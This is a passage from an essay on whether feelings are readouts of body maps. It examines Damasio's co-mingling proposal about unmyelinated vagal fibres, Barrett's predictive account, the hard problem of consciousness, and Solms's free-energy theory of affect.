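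Expectation can't be the whole explanation, since Roger didn't know the water would be cold and it still hurt him. Barrett and Seth can say that a strong enough error overrides the prediction, and that a ten-year backache still hurts because the brain keeps predicting it and gives little weight to signals to the contrary. But if the brain can rely on the body's signals in one case and discount them in the other, their theories can explain almost any result unless researchers measure the weighting separately. *Arts engagement, active inference, and allostatic regulation* notes a related gap between allostasis and the mathematics of prediction. To show that allostasis is the process the mathematics describes, researchers would have to specify the brain's model, its errors and the weight it gives them. It is well established that hearts speed up early, but this doesn't show that the brain computes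 feelings in the way Barrett and Seth propose.

### The allostatic and interoceptive network

Kleckner, Barrett and colleagues (2017) looked for the brain system that Barrett's theory requires. They used studies that traced nerve fibres in macaque monkeys to list connections between regions that control the organs and the part of the insula that receives signals from the organs. Activity in the corresponding human regions rose and fell together in 280 people resting in a scanner, and again in a second sample of 270. The regions formed two overlapping networks that neuroscientists already knew. One is most active when people remember, imagine or think about themselves, and the other responds to events that matter to them.

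In another 41 people, the researchers measured how much each person sweated while looking at emotional pictures and asked how aroused they felt. Sweating matched reported arousal more closely in people with stronger connections between the insula and part of the cingulate cortex.

That study used 3-tesla scanners, which blur the small nuclei of the brainstem. A team that included Barrett and Marta Bianciardi later repeated the work at 7 tesla in about 90 people, with a resolution of around a millimetre. They found more than 90% of the connections they expected from animal studies, including links to the periaqueductal grey, the parabrachial nucleus and the NTS. The newer map therefore includes both the brainstem regions that Damasio emphasises and the cortical regions that Barrett emphasises.

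Neither study tests whether the network predicts anything. The volunteers in the main samples were lying still, with no upcoming demand on their bodies. Activity that rises and falls together doesn't show which region influences which, or whether the signals between them carry predictions or reports of the body's present state. If the brain maps the body's present state, we would also expect the regions that control the organs to connect with those that sense them. If feeling depended on predictions from the front of the insula and the cingulate cortex, Patient B and Roger should have lost much more feeling than they did. Barrett could answer that the rest of the network, including the brainstem, took over, which would bring her account closer to Damasio's.

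### What remains of the readout

Psychologists once thought that the feeling of knowing an answer came from a mechanism that read memory directly. Fernández Velasco and Loev explain that most psychologists abandoned this view in the 1990s, partly because they could make things feel familiar just by making them clearer. The feeling was an inference from clues, and it could be wrong about the memory. Thirst is similar, since a cold mouth is treated as a clue that water is on its way.

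Thomas Fuchs, a psychiatrist and philosopher, objects to describing feelings as representations of the body. In *The Circularity of the Embodied Mind* (2020), he points out that Damasio describes feelings as arising from maps of the body but also writes of a "functional fusion" of the body's states with the perception of them. If the two fuse, Fuchs argues, nothing in the brain stands for the body, because a representation must be able to stand for something absent. He concludes that the brain and body resonate with each other, and that feelings belong to the whole organism.

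Evidence from thirst counts against Fuchs here. When a mouse has just drunk its fill, its blood is still too concentrated, but its thirst neurons already behave as if its blood had recovered. Their activity corresponds to a condition that doesn't exist yet, which is what Fuchs's definition of a representation requires.

Feelings can still be called "readouts" in the sense that they concern the body and signals from the body keep them roughly accurate, but the word is misleading if it suggests a direct measurement of the present. A feeling is less like a fuel gauge than like the display of how many miles a car has left, which combines the fuel in the tank with assumptions about the road ahead. How much of a feeling is forecast probably varies. The pain of a pinprick needs hardly any forecasting because pulling the hand away works at once, while thirst needs more because drinking takes so long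 to have an effect.

Damasio could accept most of this. His as-if body loop already lets the brain map a state that the body is not in, although he treats this as a supplement to ordinary feeling, whereas Barrett treats something like it as the normal case. His later emphasis on co-mingling is harder to fit with this view. If co-mingling alone turned a shift in osmolality into thirst, the thirst should last as long as the shift, but a long drink ends thirst before the shift is corrected.

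## Are the nerves that sense the body different in a way that matters for feeling?

Damasio's idea of co-mingling depends on how nerves are built. He and his colleagues think the fibres carrying signals from the body's interior are open to the tissue and fluid around them, while those for sight, hearing, movement and thought are mostly sealed off. If they are right, feelings depend on a particular kind of nerve as well as on what its signals represent.

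### Thin, slow fibres

Suppose the walker treads on a thorn. Signals travel up the leg along axons, the long fibres of nerve cells, as brief electrical pulses called spikes. Many axons have a fatty wrapping called myelin, with small gaps along its length. A spike jumps from gap to gap, so it travels much faster than it would along a bare axon of the same width.

Fibres with thick myelin, such as those for touch, conduct at 14 to 60 metres a second. The spinal cord is about a metre from the foot, so touch signals from the foot reach it within 0.07 seconds. Most pain and temperature signals travel to lamina I along thinner fibres, which are either unmyelinated (C fibres) or lightly myelinated (Aδ fibres). These conduct at 1 to 8 metres a second, so the same journey takes between 0.125 and 1 second. Aδ fibres are faster than C fibres, which is why a sharp pain often comes before a dull, burning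 one.

Most fibres in the vagus nerve are unmyelinated C fibres. Damasio and Carvalho put the unmyelinated share at about 80% and say that most of the rest have little myelin. Shaffer, Barrett and Quigley (2023), in *Signal processing in the vagus nerve*, cite measurements of 85% in the neck and 99% in the abdomen from human organ donors. The brainstem regions that receive these signals, including the NTS, the parabrachial nucleus and the periaqueductal grey, also have little myelin.

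The airways and oesophagus are exceptions, since about half of their vagal sensory fibres have myelin, according to *Avoiding off-target effects in electrical stimulation of the cervical vagus nerve*. The myelinated fibres include those that detect stretch in the lungs and a type in the windpipe that responds to touch and acid and triggers coughing.

### What can reach an unmyelinated axon

Even C fibres have some covering. A Schwann cell, the kind of support cell that makes myelin in the body's nerves, wraps around several fibres at once to form a Remak bundle. Singer and Damasio think this still leaves each axon partly open to its surroundings.

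One consequence is volume transmission, in which a chemical spreads through the fluid between cells and affects any cell with a suitable receptor. At a synapse, by contrast, a neuron releases a chemical into a narrow gap, and the cell on the other side responds. Some unmyelinated axons have receptors along their whole length. Damasio and Carvalho see an advantage in this, because an axon that could sense chemicals only at its tip would need many more branches to sample the same amount of tissue.

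Singer and Damasio list serotonin, ATP, vasopressin and three other substances that experiments have shown play a role in the vagus. In some of these experiments, researchers removed a nerve from the body and applied the chemical to it. This shows that the axons can respond, but not that they are exposed to enough of the chemical in a living person to do so. Singer and Damasio acknowledge that few studies have characterised the molecules, and that researchers need to find out how far each one spreads and how long it lasts.

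Another possible consequence is ephaptic coupling. Every spike drives current through the fluid outside the axon, and this current can make another axon more or less likely to fire if it is close enough. In 1940 Katz and Schmitt studied such effects between two adjacent nerve fibres from a crab's leg. Myelin reduces this coupling by insulating axons and keeping them further apart.

The gaps in the blood–brain barrier are a separate feature because they depend on blood vessels, not myelin. The area postrema, which lies beside the NTS, has vessels with pores that let hormones and proteins through. It detects toxins in the blood and can trigger vomiting before the gut absorbs more of them. The subfornical organ, which detects the concentrated blood that leads to thirst, has similar vessels. Damasio and Damasio write that the clusters of sensory nerve cells outside the brain also lack a protective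 barrier.

Physiologists have established these gaps in the blood-brain barrier more firmly than anything else in the proposal. In the area postrema, blood chemistry reaches neurons directly. But those neurons pass what they detect to the nucleus of the solitary tract (NTS) largely through synapses, so from then on the signal is much like any other in the brain.

Damasio and his colleagues call the combined effect of all this "co-mingling". Damasio and Damasio consider it the main feature responsible for homeostatic feelings. They also think it helps explain why feelings are felt at all, which is a different question from whether nerves work this way.

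### Do vagal fibres influence one another?

Ephaptic coupling is the least certain part of the proposal. In 2013 Damasio and Carvalho thought it likely to occur among the unmyelinated axons that carry signals from the body, and suggested that it might contribute to a feeling by synchronising many neurons. Singer and Damasio more cautiously call it plausible, and say that researchers still need to confirm that it occurs in the interoceptive system and work out what it does for feelings. Shaffer and colleagues, including Damasio's rival Lisa Feldman Barrett, thought the idea was worth investigating but knew of no test of it in the vagus.

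A 1985 study by Meyer and colleagues, which Singer and Damasio cite, reported coupling between unmyelinated fibres in a peripheral nerve of the monkey. The vagus may be less favourable to coupling because many of its bundles contain axons of different widths. In the computer models that Shaffer and colleagues review, coupling is stronger when axons are densely packed but can be weaker when their widths differ. *Laterality, sexual dimorphism, and human vagal projectome heterogeneity shape neuromodulation* reports that even the smaller compartments within some human vagal bundles typically contain both myelinated and unmyelinated fibres.

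The bundles also split and merge along the nerve, about every 0.56 millimetres in a 5-centimetre stretch of the human vagus. A fibre from the stomach may therefore run beside many different fibres on its way to the brain. Shaffer and colleagues think this could allow signals from different organs to combine before they reach the brainstem. In pigs, sensory fibres share some bundles with the fibres that carry commands to the organs, so commands might alter sensory signals too.

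Too much mixing of signals in the vagus would be a problem for Damasio's account, because the brain could no longer tell which organ a signal came from. But most of the responsive NTS neurons that Ran and colleagues recorded were specific to one organ. So either coupling in the vagus is weak, or the brainstem removes most of its effects, perhaps through the inhibition within the NTS that helps keep signals from different organs apart.

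Better evidence that vagal neurons affect each other without synapses comes from the nodose ganglion, the cluster near the base of the skull that contains most of their cell bodies. When some cells there fire repeatedly, their neighbours become more likely to fire, apparently because a chemical spreads between them. Damasio's group has studied the same effect in the clusters beside the spine, according to a list of its work on the USC Dornsife website. Those clusters also contain the cell bodies of ordinary touch fibres, so the effect may not be specific to interoception.

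### Graded signals and spikes

Singer and Damasio compare myelinated pathways to digital circuits, because a spike either occurs or does not. They compare interoceptive pathways to analogue devices, in which signals vary continuously. Chemicals around an unmyelinated axon may change its voltage too little to cause a spike, but the change can still spread along the axon and alter how much transmitter later spikes release.

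Some axons do work this way, but one of the clearest demonstrations, published by Alle and Geiger in 2006, used axons in the rat hippocampus, which is best known for its role in memory. Singer and Damasio assign memory, along with perception of the outside world, reasoning and language, to what they call the "modern mind", which they say relies mainly on digital signals.

These small changes also fade with distance. In the hippocampus, they spread a few tenths of a millimetre. If one loses half its strength every 0.3 millimetres, only about a thousandth is left after 3 millimetres, and the walker's stomach is roughly 40 centimetres from the brainstem. Signals that the stomach is full therefore have to travel up the vagus as spikes, in both unmyelinated and myelinated fibres. Graded changes could still matter near the end of the axon in the brainstem, or by making spikes more or less likely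 along the way.

Spikes can also convey graded information, because a neuron can fire faster as a stimulus gets stronger, as myelinated touch fibres do when something presses harder on the skin. Vision even begins without spikes, since rods and cones respond to light with graded voltages. Interoception may rely more on graded signalling than vision does overall, but we can't infer from a graded signal that it will lead to a feeling.

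### Other nerves with the same features

In *Interoception and the origin of feelings* (2021), Carvalho and Damasio claim that exteroceptive systems have neither the unusual physiology of interoception nor its direct interaction between nerves and the rest of the body. The olfactory nerve, which carries smell signals, is a counterexample to the claim about physiology. According to *Experimental and theoretical probe on mechano- and chemosensory integration*, its axons have no myelin and run in bundles of dozens, only nanometres apart. In a mathematical model of such a bundle, a spike in one axon could set off spikes in all the others. The nerve's sensory endings also lie in the mucus of the nose, where chemicals from outside reach them directly.

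Defenders of the proposal could point out that smells are unusually likely to be pleasant or disgusting, as they might expect if bare axons are linked to valence. But Damasio and Carvalho class smell with sight and hearing, as a sense whose valence comes from the body, so they would have to treat it as a partial exception to use this defence.

Researchers have also studied ephaptic coupling more closely in the cerebellum, which coordinates movement, than in the vagus. *Increased understanding of complex neuronal circuits in the cerebellar cortex* describes how certain cells wrap their endings around the axons of the large Purkinje cells and briefly inhibit them with an electric field, largely without synapses. *Fields or firings?* describes another form of coupling among Purkinje cells in mice, as well as effects in the hippocampus and cortex of rats. The cerebellum also contains an enormous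 number of unmyelinated axons, yet people with severe cerebellar damage, and the few people born without a cerebellum, are conscious and have feelings.

Myelin does not always prevent ephaptic coupling. Shaffer and colleagues cite evidence of it between myelinated fibres in healthy nerve tissue from rats. *Modelling the effects of ephaptic coupling on selectivity and response patterns* (Capllonch-Juan and Sepulveda, 2020) reports that, in a computer model, coupling between myelinated axons increased the number of axons that an electrical stimulus activated.

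Singer and Damasio acknowledge that a small portion of the neurons behind the modern mind have no myelin, and say this allows occasional analogue signalling. But many short axons within the cortex also lack myelin, as do many of the axons that connect its two halves. Volume transmission is common in the cortex too, because dopamine, serotonin and noradrenaline can spread beyond the synapses that release them.

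Most invertebrates have little or no myelin, though some worms and crustaceans have similar sheaths. A crab uses unmyelinated axons both to see and to sense its gut. Damasio could accept that crabs feel, since he thinks feeling is much older than the cortex. But the lack of myelin could not explain why a crab would feel the state of its gut and not, in his sense, feel what it sees.

Feelings can also depend on myelinated fibres. In 2019 Nagi and colleagues described pain fibres in human skin that conduct about as fast as touch fibres, and found that stimulating a single one caused pain. The urge to breathe is another example. In 1954 Ward Fowler had volunteers hold their breath for as long as they could, then take a few breaths of a gas mixture that did not correct their blood gases. They felt relief and could hold their breath again. Signals from the moving lungs and chest probably caused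 the relief, and many of these signals travel along myelinated fibres.

Damasio could reply that no single feature matters, and that interoception is unusual in combining them all. Damasio and Damasio mention one feature that does distinguish it from sight and hearing: the nervous system lies inside the body it senses and can act on it directly, for example by releasing chemicals that reduce the pain of an injury. It has no such relation to a tree or a bear that it sees. This relation is a better candidate than myelin for what makes interoception special, but a nervous system with thick myelin everywhere would have it too.

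### Why thin fibres may lack myelin

Myelin takes energy and space to make and maintain. In axons below a certain width, it speeds up signals too little to justify this. In the body's nerves, nearly all axons thinner than about a micrometre lack myelin. If this is the whole explanation, interoceptive fibres lack myelin because they are thin.

Damasio and Carvalho consider whether evolution added myelin only where speed mattered enough to justify it. They object that pain and basic regulation are urgent, yet depend on unmyelinated fibres. But much regulation isn't urgent on the scale of a second. Blood sugar and osmolality change over minutes or hours, so a slow signal makes almost no difference. Where an extra second would matter, as in coughing, controlling each breath or pulling a foot off a thorn, myelinated fibres usually take part. The exceptions in the vagus therefore fit the explanation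 they reject.

They suggest that myelin has drawbacks as well as benefits, and that evolution kept it off interoceptive axons so that chemicals and currents could reach them. This is compatible with the idea that the fibres were thin and bare to save resources, since evolution may then have added receptors to the exposed surface. Bare axons would then be useful for sensing the body even if the lack of myelin had nothing to do with feeling as such.

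### What an experiment would have to show

If non-synaptic signalling includes everything that acts on neurons by spreading through fluid, it changes feelings. People become hungrier when researchers infuse the hormone ghrelin into their blood. Some chemotherapy drugs make cells in the gut release serotonin, which excites vagal fibres. Blocking the relevant serotonin receptors reduces vomiting and, less reliably, nausea. But Damasio's rivals can accept these facts, because in each case the chemical could simply change which neurons fire, and the feeling could depend on the firing.

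Trigeminal neuralgia may be an example of ephaptic coupling changing a feeling. In this condition, a light touch or cold wind on the face sets off stabbing pain. Often a blood vessel has pressed on the root of the trigeminal nerve, which carries touch and pain signals from the face, and damaged its myelin. One common explanation is that spikes in the touch fibres then excite neighbouring pain fibres. If so, coupling causes the pain, but it does so by making pain fibres in a damaged nerve fire when they shouldn't.

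To support the stronger claim, researchers would have to change the non-synaptic signalling without changing the spikes that reach the brainstem, and find that the feeling changed anyway. Destroying the C fibres would not be enough, because it would stop both kinds of signal. *The physiology, anatomy and stimulation of the vagus nerve in epilepsy* describes an experiment in which stimulating the vagus still reduced seizures in rats after researchers destroyed these fibres with capsaicin. A similar experiment on feeling could show whether C fibres are necessary, but not which kind of signal mattered.

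Adding myelin would be more informative. In 2005 Taveggia and colleagues increased neuregulin-1, a growth signal, in axons that normally have no myelin, and Schwann cells in the culture dish began to myelinate them. If researchers could do this to the vagal C fibres of living mice, they could give the animals something that makes them ill and see whether they learned to avoid its taste. Myelin would also make the spikes arrive sooner, so the researchers would have to record them and compare mice whose brainstems received similar patterns. The mice with added myelin should learn less if co-mingling along the nerve contributes to feeling bad, and just as well if only the spikes matter. Learned avoidance is only indirect evidence of feeling, as LeDoux would point out.

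*First‐in‐human microelectrode recordings from the vagus nerve during clinical vagus nerve stimulation* reports recordings from the necks of people who had implanted stimulators for epilepsy. Because people can say whether they feel sick, researchers could in principle combine such recordings with a drug that blocks receptors partway along the nerve, and ask an awake volunteer to rate nausea while the recorded spikes stayed the same. In practice this would be very difficult, because C fibres are thin and their signals are hard to pick out. In one set of recordings from anaesthetised patients, most of the responses to stimulation came from myelinated fibres.

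## Does mapping the body explain why feelings are felt?

Suppose researchers add myelin to the vagal fibres of mice, and the treated mice no longer avoid a food that made them ill. This would suggest that nausea depends on contact between nerves and the surrounding tissue. It would not explain why a mouse or a person feels sick at all, since the same nerves might set off vomiting and avoidance in an animal that felt nothing.

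In *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness* (1995), the philosopher David Chalmers separated two kinds of question about the mind. He called one kind the easy problems. These are questions about how a person or animal does something, such as telling two stimuli apart or reporting what it sees. Chalmers considered them easy because a mechanism that does the job fully answers them, although finding it may take a century or more. *Moving Forward on the Problem of Consciousness*, his reply to commentators, lists internal monitoring among the easy problems. Body maps are a form of internal monitoring, so on his view even a complete account of how the brain maps the body would solve an easy problem.

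The hard problem is why experience accompanies any of these processes. The feeling of thirst is distinct from what thirst does. A walker's nervous system could register the concentrated blood, dry the mouth and send the walker to look for water, and the walker might still have no experience at all. Philosophers call such a creature a zombie. Chalmers argues that because we can conceive of zombies, facts about mechanisms don't settle facts about experience. Many philosophers reject that inference, since people can conceive of things that are impossible. But the problem doesn't depend on zombies, because someone could describe every step of the thirst loop and still have no reason to predict that any of them would be felt.

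*Function and Phenomenology* replies that Chalmers's question, why experience "accompanies" certain functions, assumes that the two are different things. If thirst simply is a certain activity of the body and brain, asking why it accompanies that activity is like asking why water accompanies H₂O. But chemists accept that water is H₂O because the behaviour of the molecules explains why water boils, freezes and dissolves salt. Nobody can yet explain the urgency of thirst in the same way from a pattern of firing in the brainstem. Anyone who identifies feelings with body maps also has to say which maps, because Damasio thinks that people never feel many of them.

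In a passage of his 2021 book that Lundh quotes, Damasio calls Chalmers's question "the wrong question" because it asks how processes in the brain produce experience, when the rest of the body contributes too. He may be right about the body, but the question is just as hard when asked about the brain and the body together, and Chalmers had already asked it about physical processing in general in his 1995 paper.

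Damasio and his colleagues have given three reasons why an organism should feel its body maps: feeling makes regulation more flexible, a state has to be conscious to guide action, and the body and the nervous system are in direct contact.

### Flexible regulation

Damasio and Carvalho think that evolution favoured felt maps because feeling, through attention and learning, allows more flexible corrections. The difficulty is that they also think much happens without feeling. The control of the heart and hormones is unfelt, and their 2013 paper lists some aspects of recognising faces and making decisions among the processes that can be unconscious.

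Some of the evidence for those examples comes from Damasio's own laboratory. In 1985 Tranel and Damasio showed photographs to patients who could no longer recognise faces after brain damage. The patients sweated more when they saw familiar people, although they couldn't say who they were. In 1997 Bechara, Damasio and colleagues interrupted players of the card game at intervals and asked what they thought was going on. Healthy players began sweating and moving to the safer decks before they could explain what was wrong with the risky ones.

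The card game is weaker evidence than it looks. In 2004 Maia and McClelland asked players more detailed questions and found that they usually knew more than the original questions had revealed. Players who couldn't explain the decks may also have felt uneasy about them. The original study is therefore better evidence of learning without explicit knowledge than of learning without feeling. Still, if bodily signals can improve decisions without awareness, as Damasio and Carvalho believe, learning can't be the only reason people are aware of those signals.

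Attention raises a similar problem. Damasio and Carvalho's table of examples lists attention to the injured limb among the bodily actions involved in pain, and attention to the bear as part of the emotion of fear. In their scheme, these actions come before the feeling and can happen without it.

They do suggest that people feel a disturbance only when it excites enough nerve fibres at once. This may be roughly when feeling starts, but a slight disturbance differs from a severe one only in degree. If 100 active fibres cause no experience, it isn't clear why 1,000 should.

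Perhaps strong signals spread further through the brain, to the systems for memory, planning and speech. But then the spread would produce the feeling, and the map would only supply its content. This is close to the global neuronal workspace theory, which holds that people become conscious of information when the brain makes it widely available. Singer and Damasio think this theory is incomplete because even a highly integrated system needs homeostatic feelings to anchor it before consciousness can emerge. That may be true of consciousness as a whole, but it assumes the feelings without explaining them.

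If feeling does make regulation more flexible, natural selection would explain why feeling spread, but only once some animals already had it. Similarly, selection explains why so many species have kept eyes with lenses, while optics explains how a lens forms an image. Damasio and Carvalho have explained feeling by selection. They acknowledge that nobody has fully identified the conditions that turn a map into a feeling, which would be the counterpart of the optics.

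### Guiding action

Singer and Damasio argue that homeostatic feelings have to be "spontaneously known" to the organism, because otherwise they couldn't guide its responses. But the body often responds without such knowledge. When someone treads on a thorn, a spinal reflex starts to lift the foot before they feel any pain. In Damasio and Carvalho's account of hunger, a map of low blood sugar triggers corrections that include the search for food as well as salivation. Damasio and Damasio call bacterial behaviour intelligent, although they think a bacterium knows nothing about what it is doing.

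They answer that bacteria and plants have only fixed, covert ways of regulating themselves, whereas feeling allows an animal to regulate its life by choice and deliberation. Blindsight in people provides some support for this. Patients with this condition have damage to the visual cortex and say they see nothing in part of their visual field, but can point accurately to objects there if made to guess. They rarely use the information without prompting, so a thirsty patient would presumably not reach for a glass of water in the blind area.

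In 1995 the philosopher Ned Block criticized this argument for confusing two senses of "conscious". Information is conscious in one sense if a person can use it freely in reasoning, speech and action, and in the other if there is something it is like to have it. Patients with blindsight lack both kinds of consciousness of the glass, so their failure to reach for it doesn't show that the missing experience is responsible. Their inability to use the information freely would explain it just as well.

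The same ambiguity affects the word "known" in Singer and Damasio's argument. For the walker to plan a route to water, the information that the body is short of water has to be available to the systems that plan. Chalmers counts explaining this availability among the easy problems. To show that planning also requires feeling, Singer and Damasio would need to show that information can't become available in this way unless the person feels it. That may well be true of human beings, but a theory of feeling should explain why.

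Diabetes shows that a feeling can be useful and also partly replaceable. Low blood sugar normally makes people shaky, sweaty and hungry. Some people who have had diabetes for years lose these warnings, and they have severe episodes several times as often as others. Many of them now wear a sensor that sounds an alarm when their blood sugar falls, prompting them to eat. They know their blood sugar is low and act on it without feeling it. Damasio could fairly reply that they have to hear the alarm, and that they care about it only because they feel other things, such as fear. The example therefore shows that knowing about a homeostatic disturbance is different from feeling it, and that the knowledge can guide behaviour without the feeling, but not that people could act without any experience.

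### Contact between nerves and body

Damasio now relies most on the idea that the nervous system is closely intertwined with the body it senses. In a passage from his 2021 book that Lundh quotes, he writes that this leaves "little distance between feelings and the things felt". In 2018 he wrote that the division between perceiver and perceived breaks down in feeling, and that feeling is "the mental aspect of that unity". When the walker looks at a tree, the tree is separate from the perception of it, but Damasio thinks there is no such separation when the walker feels tired.

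Lundh takes this to mean that a person can't feel tired and then find out that they were wrong. This is plausible about the feeling itself, but it doesn't follow that the feeling accurately reflects the state of the body. Thirst, for example, disappears before the concentrated blood that caused it returns to normal.

Even if there were no distance between the body and its map, the hard problem of why any physical process is experienced at all would remain. Co-mingling, if it works as Damasio thinks, would narrow that distance by mixing signals from the tissue with signals from the nerves. But the mixture is still a physical process, and we can ask why it feels like something just as we could about the map.

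Liver cells also sit almost directly in the fluid of the blood, because the liver's smallest vessels have pores like those of the area postrema. They respond to insulin and glucose, and tiny channels connect each cell to its neighbours. Hardly anyone thinks that the liver feels anything. If the reason is that liver cells don't fire electrical spikes, the insulin-producing cells of the pancreas are a better comparison, because they fire in response to glucose and neighbouring cells fire together.

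Damasio and Damasio have a reply, which they use against the psychologist Arthur Reber's argument that all cells are conscious, including bacteria. They argue that a single cell can't represent its own condition. Without a nervous system, an organism can't make maps or images of itself, and therefore can't experience its situation. The same would apply to the liver and the pancreas. On this view, an organism needs both contact and a map to feel.

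But an organism can have both unmyelinated fibres and a map of its organs without feeling what is mapped. Many of the fibres that carry blood pressure signals lack myelin, and the signals go to the NTS, the brainstem region with the best evidence for a map of the organs, yet most people never feel their blood pressure. Damasio can say that anaesthetised mice don't feel their mapped organs because they aren't awake, but people with high blood pressure are awake, so he would need a further condition to explain why most of them don't feel it.

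Lundh raises a related puzzle about anaesthetics, which also suspend the responses of bacteria and plants. Claude Bernard used ether to stop a sensitive plant from folding its leaves. Lundh wonders whether sensing in plants is therefore more like human sensation than we tend to think. Damasio instead concludes that anaesthetics act on a basic kind of sensing that consciousness requires but that isn't itself conscious. His interpretation is reasonable, since blocking something consciousness requires would also stop consciousness, but it leaves open what nervous systems add to sensing that makes it felt.

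In their 2013 paper, Damasio and Carvalho try to explain why feelings are felt by starting with individual neurons. They cite a proposal that neurons have a basic sentience because they are so exposed to the fluid around them, and suggest that changes in many exposed neurons could become synchronised and so contribute to a feeling. If "sentience" here means sensitivity to chemicals, combining many neurons gives a great deal of sensitivity but still doesn't explain how experience arises. If it means experience, the proposal assumes tiny amounts of what it is supposed to explain, and conflicts with the Damasios' claim that single cells feel nothing.

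Lundh suggests that feeling might emerge from the body's chemistry and the electrical activity of neurons as water emerges from hydrogen and oxygen. Chemists can work out from the structure of water molecules why they cling together and form a liquid at room temperature. Feeling lacks a comparable explanation, which would have to show why this mixture of chemistry and electricity has to be felt, not just that it is.

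### Searle's charge

The philosopher John Searle reviewed Damasio's *Self Comes to Mind* for The New York Review of Books in 2011. Like Damasio, he thought that consciousness was a biological phenomenon, and he considered how the brain causes it the most important question in biology. He noted that Damasio did not claim to have solved the problem, but objected that Damasio's account presupposes the consciousness it sets out to explain.

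The charge is easy to understand given Searle's definition, which *Consciousness* quotes from the review, that consciousness consists of "qualitative, subjective states of feeling or sentience or awareness". In Damasio's book, the brain builds a self on top of primordial feelings, and a mind becomes conscious when it acquires a self. If the organism feels its primordial feelings, it is already conscious in Searle's sense before the brain builds a self. If it doesn't, they are just more unfelt activity, and the book doesn't explain how adding an object, or memories and plans, would turn them into experience.

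Damasio could answer that he and Searle use the word "consciousness" differently. In his 2021 book, it means that a mind has an owner. According to the passages Lundh quotes, images could still flow through a mind without consciousness, but they would belong to nobody. This definition lets Damasio explain consciousness by starting from feeling without circularity. However, Lundh cannot find a clear account in the book of how a mind comes to know that it owns its contents. The answer also leaves the hard problem unsolved, because that problem is about feeling, whether or not we call feeling "consciousness".

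Damasio's later view makes the circularity harder to avoid. In 1999 he wrote that people often suddenly notice that they are anxious or relaxed, and realise that the feeling began some time earlier. Because he allowed for unconscious feelings then, his theory had to explain how a feeling becomes conscious. He now thinks all feelings are conscious, so there is no such step to explain. Damasio and Damasio call feelings "spontaneously conscious", which seems to mean that nothing further has to happen to a feeling to make it conscious. This may be correct, but it doesn't explain why feelings are conscious.

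Block also reviewed the book and objected to the role it gives the self. According to Ross's summary of the review in *The Inflated Self*, Block drew on an experiment by the neuroscientist Rafael Malach. Some people judged their own emotional reactions to pictures, while others had to sort the same pictures into categories very quickly. The brain circuits people use to examine their own reactions were inhibited during the fast sorting, and people said they had little awareness of themselves while doing it. They presumably still saw the pictures, so Block concluded that Damasio hadn't shown that experience requires self-awareness.

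This objection is less damaging than Searle's, because examining one's own reactions is far more elaborate than the bare feeling of being alive, which may continue while someone quickly sorts pictures. But if the self is only that bare feeling, it does little to explain experience, because it is itself an experience.

### Can there be an unfelt feeling?

Mark Solms, a neuropsychologist at the University of Cape Town, thinks the hard problem looks hard because Chalmers asked it about vision. In *The Hard Problem of Consciousness and the Free Energy Principle*, which expands on a paper he wrote with the neuroscientist Karl Friston, Solms agrees that it is reasonable to ask why seeing feels like something, since the brain can process sights without awareness. But he thinks it makes no sense to ask the same about affect, his term for feeling, because nobody could have a feeling they didn't feel.

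He also rejects the idea that the brain produces experience as the liver produces bile. In his view, the brain and experience are both appearances of one underlying thing, as lightning and thunder are of an electrical discharge, so an explanation should describe a function that fits both. His example is the finding that people can hold about seven items in mind at once, a limit that appears both in their experience and in the activity of their synapses. For feeling, he and Friston propose that the underlying function is a form of homeostasis, which they describe in terms of free energy.

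1. A living thing persists only if it stays within a limited range of states. It therefore needs a boundary, a way of sensing what disturbs it and a way of acting against the disturbance.
2. It can't observe the causes of its sensations directly, so it uses a model to predict those sensations, and corrects either the model or the world when the predictions fail. This keeps its free energy low. For a nervous system, the heart and the gut are also outside the boundary.
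3. Nothing so far requires feeling. Solms says that thermostats are not conscious and that not all living things are.
4. A complex animal has many needs, which it can't add up on a single scale. Hunger may matter more than tiredness up to a point and less beyond it, and the animal can't eat and sleep at the same time. It has to keep its needs separate and decide which comes first.
5. In a familiar situation, reflexes and habits can decide. In an unfamiliar one, the animal has to keep estimating how uncertain it is about meeting each need, and change its priorities accordingly.
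6. The animal feels this estimate. Rising uncertainty about a need is unpleasant and falling uncertainty is pleasant.

In Solms's equations, the estimate is a quantity called precision, the confidence that the system places in a signal or prediction. If e is the error between what the system predicted and what it sensed, and ω is precision, then for a single signal:

F = ½(ωe² − ln ω)

rate of change of ω = ½(1/ω − e²)

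Under the second formula, precision falls when errors are large and rises when they are small, until ω equals 1/e². Suppose the walker's errors have been steady at 0.5, so that ω is 4 and free energy, F, is about −0.2. (It can be negative because the formula leaves out constants.) Then the stream the walker was relying on turns out to be dry, and the error rises to 2. With ω still at 4, free energy jumps to about 7.3. As ω falls towards 0.25, free energy drops to about 1.2. Solms identifies affect with this adjustment of ω, so the walker's loss of confidence would be a bad feeling.

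The formulas show how a system could change its priorities when its predictions fail, but they don't include anything that makes the change a feeling. Someone can work through the example on paper, and nothing on the paper feels worse when the stream is dry. Solms could reply that the walker may die, while the paper has nothing at stake. That explains why the change is bad for the walker, but not why the walker feels it, since drought is bad for a plant too and Damasio doesn't think the plant feels it.

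Solms first introduces quality in step 4. He argues that because the animal's needs differ in kind, it has to distinguish them qualitatively, by something like a colour code or a flavour. But "qualitative" can mean that two quantities belong to different categories, or that they feel different. A household budget keeps rent and food in separate columns, and the family may put one before the other when money is short, but the columns don't feel like anything. Solms's argument supports separate categories but doesn't show that they have to feel different.

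Solms concedes that unconscious "feelings" could conceivably do the same job if evolution had found another way. He replies that this is true of any biological function. Walking doesn't necessarily require legs, but vertebrates walk on legs, and nobody finds that mysterious. The comparison would work if we understood how precision produces feeling as well as we understand how legs produce walking. Since he grants that an unfelt state could have done the job, we can still ask why the state that does it in us is felt, which is Chalmers's question.

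He is right that an unfelt feeling is a contradiction, but this only settles how to use the word "feeling". A widow is by definition someone whose spouse has died, but the definition doesn't explain how any particular spouse died. Likewise, if a state must be felt to count as a feeling, we still have to explain why any state of the brain or body is felt.

*Mark Solms, Consciousness as Precision Optimization* (Solms, Douglass and colleagues, 2022) records a seminar in which Solms anticipated this objection. He said his claim rested on evidence, not on the meaning of the word. His evidence included children born without most of their cortex, the patient who lost both insulae, and a patient who became deeply sad when current passed through her midbrain. These cases are evidence about where in the brain feelings arise, which is one of the easy problems, but they can't show that the process there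 had to be felt.

In the same seminar, Solms disagreed that feeling is a perception of the body. He thinks interoception is just another kind of perception and raises the same problem as vision, since the brain can also perceive the body without awareness. If he is right, body maps can't explain feeling, even for someone who accepts the rest of his theory, and the regulation of needs has to explain it instead. Damasio's theory includes such regulation, but he has put more emphasis on maps and, more recently, on contact.

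### A more modest reading

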